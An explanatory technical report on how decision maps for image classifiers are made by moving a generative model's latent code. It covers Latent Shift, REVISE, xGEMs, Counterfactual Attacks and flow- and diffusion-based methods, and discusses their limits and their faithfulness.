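# Explaining a classifier by searching a generative model's latent space: how decision maps are made and what they show

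## What is a decision map, and why use a generative model to make one?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives each class on a fixed list a score, which may be a raw number or a probability between 0 and 1. For a chest X-ray, the classes might include pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Suppose the classifier gives a patient's X-ray a high score for cardiomegaly, and the doctor asks which part of the image decided it. One kind of answer is a decision map, a picture that marks where the X-ray changes when a second program, a generative model, redraws it to lower or raise that score. The generative model has learned from many examples to produce images of a certain kind.

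The classifier gives a score without explaining it. Most image classifiers are neural networks. These typically have millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Fong, 2020, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*), and the doctor could not learn the reason for a score by reading them. For cardiomegaly, the doctor at least knows that the score should depend on the size of the heart. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, contrast this with classifiers that predict a future risk, such as death within five years, where nobody knows in advance which features of the X-ray should matter.

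One can still alter the image and watch the score. Everything then depends on which alterations one allows.

### Changing pixels

The smallest alteration is a slight change to one pixel. The gradient of the score lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. For an image x with score f(x), the gradient is written ∂f/∂x. A computer can calculate it with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Drawing the size of each entry at its pixel's position produces a saliency map, a picture of each pixel's importance to the score. Karen Simonyan and colleagues published this method in 2014, and many refinements followed.

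Plain gradient maps are hard to read. Fong describes them as often quite noisy, and on chest X-rays Cohen and colleagues saw a speckled pattern that people usually smooth away with a blur. The maps can also miss pixels that matter, because a classifier that is already almost certain barely responds to a small change in any pixel, even one in the object that produced the score. Fong reproduces an example in which a photograph of a goldfinch brightens gradually from black. The goldfinch score levels off at about a tenth of full intensity, and the gradient is small from there on, although the bird is only then coming into clear view.

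Instead of drawing the gradient, we can follow it by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the cardiomegaly score and repeating until the classifier's answer flips. Usually this makes no visible change to the image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds roughly 200,000 numbers, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, and a tiny shift in each can add up to a large shift in the score. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed so that the classifier's answer flips although nothing meaningful in the image has changed. In the doctor's case, it would be an X-ray with the same large heart and a low score for cardiomegaly. It shows that the classifier responds to those tiny shifts, but the doctor can't see them or relate them to the patient's heart.

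### Covering part of the image

A coarser test is to hide a region and see whether the score falls. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the score at each position. Three years later Fong and Andrea Vedaldi turned the test into a search by having a computer learn a mask to pick out the part of an image most responsible for a classifier's decision. The mask holds a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 blurs it strongly. In one example, the blur lowered a photograph's score for "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

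Fong and Vedaldi called this a meaningful perturbation, and the main difficulty is keeping it meaningful. They preferred a small mask, because blurring the whole picture would also destroy the score but wouldn't show which part mattered. They also preferred a smooth mask, because a jagged one can create a pattern that changes the classifier's answer, much as an adversarial example does. Decision maps also search for an edit under restrictions, but they replace the blur with a different kind of edit.

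The region is replaced because covering it adds a new pattern to the image as well as removing information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used network that processes an image by sliding filters across it. The network labelled a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It was wrong whether the patches removed were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. Once a quarter of the image was covered, the network's answers mostly bore no relation to the subject. It was responding to the pattern of black squares, which its training photographs did not contain.

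Other fillings have the same weakness in principle. Grey, random noise and blur all stand in for absence, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for preferring any of them. The choice still affects which regions an explanation picks out. They tried eight fill colours with LIME, a popular method that ranks regions by switching them on and off, and for ResNet-50 the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random picks would.

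In medicine, this error can be dangerous. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label switched to "healthy", though the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted even when they didn't cover the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. Anyone who relied on the covering test would wrongly conclude that the irrelevant parts had contained the evidence for a tumour.

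Part of this damage can be repaired. Vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches, can leave patches out, and Jain and colleagues found that doing so largely removed the bias. This requires omitting the patches rather than blacking them out. The brain-scan classifier was also a transformer, but it received black pixels in their place. For classifiers that nobody can retrain or rebuild, Sridhar and colleagues used pairs of intact and blacked-out inputs to fit a simple linear correction to the output scores. The correction consistently reduced the bias across medical datasets, including chest X-rays.

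Even a perfect repair would give the doctor the wrong comparison. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, so the doctor wants to know how the classifier would score the same chest with a heart of normal size. Covering the heart shows only how the classifier scores a chest with no visible heart.

### Letting a decoder draw the change

Shrinking the heart in a chest X-ray while keeping the image believable requires a generative model that can produce X-rays. An encoder turns an image into a latent code, a short list of numbers that represents it, and a decoder (called the "generator" in some models) turns a latent code into an image. Goldwasser and Hooker used a code of 64 numbers for 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, which contain 784 numbers each. Cohen and colleagues used a code of 4,608 numbers for chest X-rays. Decoding an image's unchanged code gives a reconstruction, which resembles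 the original but doesn't match it exactly because a short code cannot hold every detail. Some generative models come without an encoder, so users must train one or search for the code that best reproduces the image.

A generator trained on real X-rays tends to produce images that look like X-rays. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. The arrangements that look like real data form the data manifold, a thin, curved sheet within the space of all images. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) follow a common practice and define the manifold as the set of images that the generator can produce. This definition is convenient, but it makes the manifold only as good as the generator, which may be unable to produce some real X-rays and may produce images that no patient could have.

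The method searches only among changes that the decoder can produce, looking for those that change the score most. The computer encodes the X-ray and again uses a gradient, this time to calculate how a small change in each number of the latent code would affect the decoded image's score. It then shifts the code in the direction that changes the score most and decodes the result. This shift is called a latent perturbation. The next section gives the equations.

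Cohen and colleagues named their version Latent Shift and described it as the exact opposite of an adversarial attack. They argued that the decoder keeps the image on the data manifold and so prevents stray pixels from changing, although later work disputes how far a decoder can guarantee this. When they kept the latent code small enough, the size of the heart appeared to change along with the cardiomegaly score. Goldwasser and Hooker showed the same effect in a simpler setting, using digits. Their classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0. As they moved the latent code to raise the score for 6, the stroke at the top left of the digit grew longer, which is the change a person would make with a pen.

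Some earlier methods required developers to train the generative model and the classifier together, which ruled out classifiers already in use. Latent Shift works with an existing classifier without changing it, as long as gradients can be calculated through the classifier. Developers can also use one decoder to compare several classifiers on the same X-ray.

### From counterfactual to map

An altered X-ray that gets a different answer is a counterfactual image, meaning a version of the input changed as little as possible to make the classifier respond differently. The idea reached machine learning largely through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was about European data protection law and dealt with decisions about people rather than images. In its example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and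 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can act on that without knowing how the program works.

The example comes from a search with two aims. The new input should get the chosen target score, and it should be as close as possible to the original. The computer adds a penalty for missing the target to a penalty for distance, and increases the weight on the first until the score is near enough to the target. The designer chooses how to measure distance, and this choice affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues favoured a measure that tends to give answers that change only a few variables, because people find such answers easier to follow.

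They also saw that images would be difficult. With the wrong measure of distance, the smallest change that flips an image classifier is an adversarial example, and they suspected that such pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. They argued that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as a nearby one, and they thought that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could better describe what real images are like. A decoder is an attempt to provide that description. REVISE, a method by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues, moved the search to the latent code, and *LeapFactual* (2025) lists it among methods that place a generative model in front of the classifier and adjust the code until the classifier's answer changes. This kind of search predates the counterfactual framing. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched a generator's input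 code for the picture that would most strongly activate a given class. They wanted a typical specimen of the class, so their search did not have to stay close to a particular image, such as a patient's X-ray.

A counterfactual image leaves the doctor to spot the difference between two X-rays. The decision map marks it. In this report the term means a picture marking where the decoded image changes when the latent code is moved so as to change the classifier's score. The comparison runs between the altered image and the reconstruction, because a comparison with the original would also pick up every detail that the encoder and decoder had lost. (Researchers in data visualisation use the same phrase for something different, a two-dimensional plot of a classifier's decision regions, as do Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP*.)

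Cohen and colleagues made such maps for two classifiers that both predicted cardiomegaly. One map mostly covered the side of the heart towards the patient's right, and the other covered both sides. An unmarked area is weaker evidence about what a classifier uses than a marked one. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a variable unchanged does not show that the variable was irrelevant, and the same holds for regions of an X-ray.

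Research in this field repeatedly uses two measures of success, flip rate and faithfulness. The flip rate is the share of altered images on which the classifier's answer changes as intended, which is easy to count. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier responds to. It is much harder to establish, partly because an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Fong compares this to an experienced doctor giving a patient a short, clear reason for a treatment. The reason may win the patient's trust without capturing how the doctor reached the decision. Similarly, a smooth patch over the heart is easier to believe than a field of speckles, but the patch has passed through a decoder, while the speckles come from the classifier alone.

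## How does the search through the decoder work?

Let x be the original image, E the encoder, D the decoder and f the classifier, so that f(x) is the score of one class, such as cardiomegaly. The encoder gives the code z = E(x), and decoding that code gives the reconstruction D(z). The search looks for a change to the code, δ, that raises the score of the decoded image as much as possible while staying within a limit r:

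maximise f(D(z + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. To lower the score, the search minimises it instead. Without the limit on ‖δ‖, the search could end at whichever code scores highest, and the decoded X-ray might no longer resemble the patient's.

Nobody can solve this exactly for large networks, but over a short distance the score changes almost in a straight line:

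f(D(z + δ)) ≈ f(D(z)) + g · δ

The latent gradient g lists how fast the score changes as each number in the code increases. The dot product g · δ multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of δ and adds the results. For a change δ of a given length, the dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so the search moves the code along g.

### From the pixel gradient to the latent gradient

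A number in the code can affect the score only through the pixels. When the number zⱼ rises slightly, pixel i of the decoded image changes at the rate ∂Dᵢ/∂zⱼ, and the change in that pixel moves the score at the rate ∂f/∂xᵢ. The chain rule multiplies the two rates and adds up the results over all pixels:

gⱼ = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂Dᵢ/∂zⱼ)

The rates ∂Dᵢ/∂zⱼ form a table J with one row for each pixel and one column for each number in the code. This table is the Jacobian of the decoder. Writing ∇f for the pixel gradient and Jᵀ for the table with its rows and columns swapped (its transpose), the sum becomes

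g = Jᵀ∇f

The latent gradient is therefore the pixel gradient multiplied by the transposed Jacobian. The pixel gradient is taken at the reconstruction D(z), the image the classifier receives during the search. The backward pass that computes the pixel gradient continues through the decoder to the code, without writing out the Jacobian.

Each column of J shows how the image changes when one number in the code rises, and the entry gⱼ measures how well column j lines up with the pixel gradient. If a pattern of pixel changes u is perpendicular to every column, so that Jᵀu = 0, the part of the pixel gradient along u adds nothing to g. A small change δ to the code alters the image by Jδ, which is a mixture of the columns, so the decoder can't draw u and the resulting step can't contain it.

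The decoder limits how the search can change an image. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, an input X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel values, while the latent code has 4,608 numbers. At any one point, a small step can therefore combine at most 4,608 independent patterns, which rules out at least 45,568 of the 50,176 independent directions in which the pixels could change. If the decoder has learned mostly smooth anatomical patterns, most of the fine speckle of an adversarial example lies in the excluded directions.

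The decoder also reweights the patterns it can produce. A latent step of λg changes the image by roughly λJJᵀ∇f, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, so the pixel gradient ∇f is multiplied by Jᵀ and then by J. This strengthens patterns that already change a lot when the latent code moves slightly, and nearly removes those that change little.

### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels and a code of two numbers, with this decoder and classifier:

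D(z) = z₁(1, 1, 0, 0) + z₂(0, 0, 1, 1)

f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The first number in the code sets the brightness of the first two pixels, and the second number sets the brightness of the last two. The pixel gradient is (4, −2, 1, 1). A saliency map shows only the absolute values, (4, 2, 1, 1), so in the map the first pixel is the brightest, the second is half as bright and the last two are a quarter as bright.

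To get the latent gradient, we add up the pixel gradient over each pair of pixels. The first entry is 4 − 2 = 2 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2, so g = (2, 2). A step of 0.1 along g adds 0.2 to both numbers in the code, which brightens all four pixels by 0.2. The score rises by 4(0.2) − 2(0.2) + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. Every pixel changes by the same amount, so the decision map is flat.

We can see what went missing by splitting the pixel gradient into two parts:

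(4, −2, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1) + (3, −3, 0, 0)

The decoder can produce the first part but not the second, which brightens one pixel of a pair while darkening the other. The classifier is most sensitive to this second kind of change. Raising x₁ by one unit while lowering x₂ by one unit would raise the score by 6. An unrestricted change to the pixels, of the same overall length as the latent step, could have raised the score by about 1.9 instead of 0.8.

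Whether the flat map is a mistake depends on the images the classifier will be used on. In any image this decoder can produce, x₁ equals x₂ and x₃ equals x₄, so the score is 2z₁ + 2z₂. A second classifier that added up the four pixels would give all these images the same scores, and so the same flat map. The difference between the two classifiers never matters in use if real images always have matching pairs, but if some don't, the map doesn't show how differently the classifiers would score them.

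The map also depends on how the decoder scales its code. Suppose z₂ drew the pattern (0, 0, 2, 2) instead. The decoder could still produce the same images, but the latent gradient would become (2, 4), and a step of 0.1 would change the last two pixels by 0.8 and the first two by only 0.2. The map would then highlight the pixels to which the classifier gives the least weight, even though the classifier has not changed. This happens because the limit r measures distance in the code, and equal distances in the code can correspond to different distances in the image. Some methods correct for this with a curved geometry, discussed in a later section.

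### Latent Shift: one gradient

In the four-pixel example, the decoder and the classifier are both linear, so the gradient is the same everywhere and one calculation is enough. In real networks, the gradient changes as the code moves. The algorithms differ mainly in how often they recalculate it and how they keep the code close to its starting point.

Latent Shift calculates it once. Cohen and colleagues find g at the starting code and then slide the code along that fixed line:

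x′ = D(z + λg)

A positive λ should raise the score and a negative λ should lower it, while λ = 0 gives the reconstruction. The method takes little compute, since a whole sequence of images needs only one backward pass and then one decoder pass per image. However, the straight-line approximation holds only near the start, and the formula cannot correct the direction further out.

If λ is too small, the score barely moves, and if it is too large, the image becomes so distorted that it no longer represents the disease. Cohen and colleagues found that the useful range of λ varied greatly between decoders, so they searched for it each time. To find the lower end, their program reduces λ in steps of 10 until the score stops falling or has fallen far enough, or until λ reaches −1,000. They aimed for a sequence in which the score fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other. They chose a larger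 fall than rise because the disease was easiest to see when the sequence removed it, whereas earlier methods had exaggerated it.

### REVISE and xGEMs: a penalty on distance

The search can instead take a short step, recalculate the gradient at the new code and repeat. The path can then bend as the gradient changes, but many short steps can also carry the code far from its starting point. Two methods that came before Latent Shift discourage this with a penalty on distance.

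Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, look for the code that minimises

L(x, D(z)) + w · ℓ(f(D(z)), target)

The first term is the distance between the original image and the decoded one. The second is the classifier's loss, a number that shrinks as the classifier's answer approaches the target label, and w sets the balance between them. The search begins at the encoder's code for x and steps against the gradient of this sum until the label switches. (The printed algorithm has a plus sign in the step, but minimising requires a minus.)

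An example with points in a plane illustrates the benefit of searching through the decoder. The data lie on a parabola, and a straight line separates the two classes. An adversarial search moves directly toward the line, leaves the parabola, and ends at a point that resembles no real data. The latent search changes a single number, which the decoder maps to a point on the parabola, so the search crosses the line where real data could lie. The decoder in this example fits the data very closely, which is much harder to achieve with photographs.

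A year later, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, presented REVISE, mainly to help people whom a program had refused credit. They began with a stricter problem: among all inputs that are sufficiently probable, find the one nearest to x that gets the desired answer. To make this solvable, they let the decoder supply the probable inputs and turned the desired answer into a loss:

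ℓ(f(D(z)), target) + w · c(x, D(z))

Here c is again a distance. The sum has the same two terms as in xGEMs, but w now multiplies the distance, so a large w keeps the image close to the original instead of pushing the label to flip. REVISE also starts from the encoder's code and stops as soon as the label changes.

Choosing w is difficult, and in one test on credit records the choice hardly mattered. When Joshi and colleagues raised w a million-fold, from 0.00001 to 10, the average distance stayed between 3,607 and 3,608. The code had barely moved at the lower weights, so most of that distance was probably reconstruction error that existed before the search began. *LeapFactual* gives a version of the formula that avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the reconstruction instead of the original.

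On photographs, the search could expose a bias that the researchers had planted. xGEMs trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond, one on a normal collection of celebrity faces and the other on a collection in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. It then searched for faces that would flip each classifier's answer and used a separate network to judge whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. Apparent gender changed in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second. For blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%. Both searches used the same decoder, so the difference must come from the classifiers. The 17% is harder to interpret, because blond hair and female faces also go together in the normal collection, from which both the first classifier and the decoder learned.

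### Plain descent and Counterfactual Attacks: no penalty

A penalty on pixel distance can discourage the very changes that an explanation needs. Brighter lighting, for example, alters every pixel in a photograph, although a person would call it a single change. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues removed the penalty and followed the classifier's loss alone. Zaher and colleagues give their rule as

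z ← z − η∇ℓ(f(D(z)), target)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the code and η, the learning rate, sets the length of each step. The image now stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

Dombrowski and colleagues used normalizing flows, which are networks that can run backwards. Running one backwards on an image gives its exact code, so there is no reconstruction error, but the code must have as many numbers as the image. The Jacobian is therefore square and invertible, so no pattern of pixels is strictly impossible to draw. The argument about excluded directions no longer applies, and the only protection is the reweighting by JJᵀ, which shrinks but does not eliminate patterns that the decoder draws faintly. Zeid and Bender (2026) add in *SCE-LITE-HQ* that methods of this type do not scale well to high-resolution images.

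Counterfactual Attacks, by Goldwasser and Hooker, also has no penalty, but it works with any generative model that has a short code, and it follows the score instead of the loss. To raise the score to a chosen target, the program does the following:

1. Encode the image to get z.
2. Decode z and check the score. If it exceeds the target, stop and return the decoded image.
3. Otherwise replace z with z + ηg, using the gradient at the current code, and return to step 2.

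To lower a score, the program subtracts ηg instead. With several classes, it follows the score of the class of interest.

If the score is a probability p and the loss is −log p, the usual choice, climbing the score and descending the loss move the code in the same direction from any starting point. The gradients differ only in length, with the score's gradient p times as long as the loss's. When the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.001, the score's gradient is a thousand times shorter, and a search that climbs the score with fixed η would be very slow. Goldwasser and Hooker used Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the length of each step, which largely removes this problem.

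They argue that earlier methods do not guarantee the desired score, because a penalty can keep the search from reaching it. Their loop does guarantee the score, but only if it ends. They suggest an optional cap on the number of steps, to save time and to discard images that have drifted too far to be recognisable. Because a search counts as finished only when it reaches the desired score, the flip rate among finished searches is always 100%. The informative results are how many searches finish and what the resulting images look like.

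The simplest demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Goldwasser and Hooker trained a four-layer classifier for one pass through the data so that it would still make some mistakes, and it reached 97% accuracy. Their generative model was a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder whose training encourages nearby codes to decode to similar images. They also penalised stray ink and rough edges when training the autoencoder, which partly explains why the results are smooth.

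The classifier had read the 6 from the previous section as a 0. The program stopped moving the code when the score for 6 passed 0.5. Every intermediate code decodes to an image, so the sequence of images shows the stroke growing. Other corrections were as easy to interpret. The classifier had taken a 7 for a 1 because the tip of the 7 dipped down, and an 8 for a 1 because the base of the 8 did not join up. For photographs of faces, the search had to do more than cross 0.5. The target was 0.75 for faces that started below 0.5 and 0.25 for the others.

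### Finding a code without an encoder

All these searches start from the code of a real image, but some generative models have no encoder to compute one. The best known are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. GAN training pits a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to turn codes into images, but no network learns to do the reverse.

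One remedy is to train an encoder, either together with the generator or afterwards with the generator held fixed. The other is to search for the code directly:

z = the code that minimises L(x, D(z))

This works much like the searches above, except that the goal is to match an image instead of reaching a score. The program decodes a trial code, measures how far the result is from x, and uses the gradient through the decoder to improve the code. Comparing pixels alone is a poor way to measure likeness, so a method by Rameen Abdal and colleagues adds a perceptual term, which compares the activity the two images produce inside a network already trained to recognise objects.

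Goldwasser and Hooker used this method with StyleGAN3, a GAN that produces convincing faces. They fine-tuned it on celebrity photographs, which took three days on four GPUs, and then searched for the code of each face. Some reconstructions were poor. In three examples they show, the reconstruction altered the person's profile, eyes or hair before the search for a counterfactual began, so the counterfactual explains the classifier's answer for a somewhat different face. They point out that any counterfactual method will struggle with an image that its generative model represents badly.

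### What changes with diffusion and flow models

The most capable image generators today don't decode a short code in a single pass. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps. A newer kind of flow model learns a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move to become a clean one, and it generates an image by following that velocity. (Its training method is called flow matching.)

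Diffusion models complicate the search. A basic one works on an array as large as the image, so it has no short code to adjust. Latent diffusion models avoid this by adding noise to the code of an ordinary encoder and decoder. The classifier was also trained on clean images, so its predictions on partly denoised ones may mean little. *DreaMR* (2023), a method for brain scans, therefore estimates the finished image at each step and gives the classifier that estimate. Finally, a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of computation, because the backward pass has to cover every step.

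Three methods from 2025 and 2026 use flows in quite different roles. PLACE stays closest to the older searches. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, keep an ordinary autoencoder and gradient descent, and use a normalizing flow only to judge how plausible each new code is. A normalizing flow can do this because it gives an exact probability density, a measure of how common codes like this one are among images of the target class. PLACE minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

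- the amount by which the target class's probability falls short of 0.55, which becomes zero once the answer has safely flipped
- the distance between the new code and the old one
- the negative logarithm of the new code's density, which is large for implausible codes
- the perceptual difference between the original image and the new one.

On MNIST, the density term raised the average log density from about −135 to −121, as intended. On celebrity faces the evidence is mixed. REVISE, which has no density term, reached a slightly higher density than PLACE (−1,909 against −1,951), but its images were much further from the originals on the perceptual measure (0.95 against 0.21). A code that is plausible according to the flow can therefore still decode to a poor image. PLACE took 1.8 times as long as REVISE on the faces and 25 times as long on the digits. The runs lasted 7,526 and 14 seconds respectively,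 but Lenkiewicz and colleagues do not give the number of images, so only the ratios are useful. CLARITY, which trains several classifiers in the latent space, was slower than PLACE on both datasets.

SCE-LITE-HQ instead searches inside a large generator that somebody else has already trained. For photographs, Zeid and Bender use Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model that works on the code of an encoder and decoder. The program encodes the image as z₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

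zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The program then removes the noise step by step. At each step, it uses the generator's velocity v to estimate the clean code in one jump, as zₜ − tv. It decodes that estimate, calculates how the classifier's loss changes with the estimated code, and moves zₜ to reduce the loss, with a penalty for distance from z₀. A mask then restores the original code wherever the image has hardly changed.

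The saving comes from cutting the chain rule short. The gradient passes through the classifier and the decoder, but the program applies it directly to the noisy code, without a backward pass through the much larger generator. The gradient is no longer exact, but each step is much cheaper. Zeid and Bender compared the method with four others that rely on a diffusion model trained for the particular dataset. They timed each on an H100, a high-end GPU, averaging three runs of 40 face images:

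| Method | Seconds per image | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SCE-LITE-HQ | 0.66 | 11.6 |
| FastDIME | 1.76 | 1.0 |
| ACE | 25.05 | 41.0 |
| DIME | 27.04 | 1.0 |
| SCE | 32.40 | 53.0 |

SCE-LITE-HQ is the fastest, though DIME and FastDIME need less than a tenth of its memory. The times cover only image generation. Each new classifier also requires some training beforehand, because the gradient comes from a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the classifier while responding more smoothly to small changes.

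On a hair-colour task, 44% of the flips found with the classifier's own gradient also flipped the surrogate, compared with 87% of those found with the surrogate's gradient. Zeid and Bender treat this percentage as a measure of how many flips are not adversarial. The comparison favours their method, since a search that follows the surrogate will tend to flip it. The image from such a search also partly reflects the surrogate, and it explains the original classifier only to the extent that the surrogate imitates it well.

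All the searches so far need a gradient through some classifier, which is unavailable when the classifier is a remote service or a person. It is still possible to try different codes and keep those that score well. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) does this with an evolutionary strategy. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, reduced the number of calls to the classifier by 19%. However, the method looks for typical examples of a class rather than small changes to a given image.

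*LeapFactual* needs only the classifier's labels. It first labels many images with the classifier, then trains a flow-matching network to carry random noise to the codes of those images, with the label as an extra input. Because the network receives the label separately, the noise end of the path doesn't need to store it and mainly stores everything else, such as the handwriting style of a digit.

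To turn an 8 into a 6, the program runs the flow backwards from the image's code with the label "8", which removes what makes it an 8, then forwards with the label "6". Running the flow all the way in both directions would replace the class entirely but lose the details of this particular 8, so the program makes many partial runs, or leaps, and the classifier relabels the image after each one. Once the classifier labels the image "6", the backward and forward runs use the same label, so they cancel out and the image stops changing. An optional last stage runs the flow further forwards than backwards, which pushes the image past the classifier's boundary towards more typical 6s.

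On digits, this reached the target label in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search using the same autoencoder and a distance penalty. LeapFactual attributes the gap to vanishing gradients, which stall the search where the score is nearly flat, often while it is crossing a region classified as a third digit. Such searches do not always stall, since Lenkiewicz and colleagues found that REVISE changed the label of every digit in their tests. On faces generated by StyleGAN3, five leaps produced the intended label 71% of the time and twenty leaps 99%, but the additional leaps also moved the images further from the originals.

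A gradient search changes the image in ways that affect the classifier's output, within what the decoder can produce. LeapFactual doesn't use the gradient, so its results mean something different. Its flow learns how images with one label differ from images with another, whatever the reason. If most faces that a classifier labels "smiling" also wear lipstick, the flow may add lipstick along with the smile, even if the classifier ignores lipstick.

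LeapFactual does most of its computation before it produces the first explanation. On one A100 GPU, training the flow took about 80 seconds for the digits, two hours for photographs of galaxies and 22 hours for the faces. The generator can be reused, but a new classifier needs a new flow because it assigns new labels. Training also takes much more computation as the code gets longer, which makes the method hard to combine with diffusion models. *CounterFlow* (2026) also uses flow matching to produce counterfactual images.

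## How is the change in the image turned into a map?

A latent search produces an altered image, and often a series of them. A decision map reduces these to one picture by subtraction. Whoever makes the map chooses how far to run the search, which image to subtract and how large a difference must be to show, and each choice changes what the reader sees.

### From a series of images to one picture

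Latent Shift moves the code z along its gradient g and decodes an image at each distance λ. Cohen and colleagues subtract the reconstruction D(z) from each image and keep the largest absolute difference that each pixel reaches anywhere in the series. For pixel i, the value in the map is

Mᵢ = max over λ of |D(z + λg)ᵢ − D(z)ᵢ|

Suppose a pixel near the edge of the heart has the value 120 in the reconstruction, then 118, 105 and 90 as the heart shrinks. The differences from 120 are 2, 15 and 30, so the map shows 30 at that pixel.

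Cohen and colleagues also tried three other ways to combine the series:

- **Mean:** average over the whole series. (The printed description averages the images themselves and leaves out the subtraction that a map would need.)
- **Lowest against highest:** subtract the image at one end of the series from the image at the other end.
- **Successive steps:** take the difference between each image and the next, then average these differences.

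They preferred the maximum because it worked best, but also remark that it is "hard to find any differences" between the four results. This is likely because each pixel changes at a nearly steady rate as λ grows. If pixel i changes at the rate cᵢ, each method gives |cᵢ| times a constant that is the same for all pixels, so the maps look identical once they are on the same scale.

The methods disagree only where a pixel changes and then changes back. If a thin bright line passes over a pixel, its value might go from 100 in the reconstruction to 130 and back to 100. Taking the maximum change gives 30, while comparing the two ends gives 0. Averaging the successive steps gives 30 if the program drops the signs first and 0 if it keeps them. The close agreement on X-rays therefore suggests that the decoded images change smoothly, but it isn't evidence that the maps are faithful to the classifier.

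### How far to move the code

In the main experiments, λ ranges from the value that lowers the classifier's score by 30% to the value that raises it by 5%. Other descriptions of the method differ slightly. The series on Cohen and colleagues' conference poster stops at the unchanged score, and the search code printed with the paper allows a fall of 0.5. Leaving out the values that raise the score probably matters little, because the largest pixel differences will usually come from the end where the score has changed most.

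Later versions take the search further. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, applied Latent Shift to photographs of faces and stopped when the score had fallen by 0.6 or begun to rise. They found that an image that had only just crossed 0.5 did not always show a clear change. Searching too far can produce artefacts, so Captum's *Adding the Latent Shift attribution method*, a proposal to include the method in a library of explanation tools, adds a rule that stops the search when the pixels have changed too much.

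Because the range is tied to the score, two maps show changes that affect their classifiers by a similar amount but may differ in size. One classifier's score might fall by 30% after the heart narrows slightly, and another's only after the heart has nearly vanished. If the program rescales each map to its own brightest pixel, the reader can't see this difference.

### Which image to subtract

Reconstructing an X-ray loses some detail, which changes the classifier's score. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect for three classifiers. On average, reconstruction lowered the score by 0.12 for X-rays labelled with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it. In the worst case, one classifier's average score for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32 on X-rays that had the condition.

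Subtracting the reconstruction keeps the lost detail out of the map but can't recover that detail. Whatever raised the original score from 0.32 to 0.54 is missing from both the reconstruction and the altered image, so it can't appear in their difference.

Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, instead put the lost detail back. They compute the residual R = x − D(z₀), where x is the original image and z₀ its code, and add R to every image that the search decodes. (The printed formula has the subtraction the wrong way round.) The search then starts from the original image exactly, with its original score. When they compare the original with the final image, the residual cancels:

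x − (D(z) + R) = D(z₀) − D(z)

The map is still a difference between two decoded images, but the classifier's input during the search included the residual, the fine detail that the decoder couldn't reproduce. The drawback is that the residual stays in place, so if the search moves the edge of a heart, any fine texture in the residual remains at the old edge.

### Why this class and not another?

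CDeepEx explains why the classifier chose one class over a particular alternative, such as a 4 over a 9. It searches for the code nearest to z₀ at which the two classes are equally likely and every other class is less likely. In the map, red marks what would have to be added to the image to turn it into the alternative, and blue marks what would have to be removed. For one 4, the explanation was the open gap at the top, which would be closed in a 9.

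The condition on other classes prevents a common failure. When Feghahati and colleagues ran their own version of xGEMs, which lacks this condition, the search often reached an image where the 4 and the 9 tied but a third digit scored higher than both. The resulting map contained pieces of that third digit.

To test whether the map would reveal a planted bias, the researchers put a grey square in the top left corner of every 8 in the training data. The trained network recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s, but it labelled 77% of other digits as 8 when the square was added to them. When CDeepEx was used to explain why the network had not labelled a digit as 8, its map marked the missing square. None of the three other methods tested marked it clearly.

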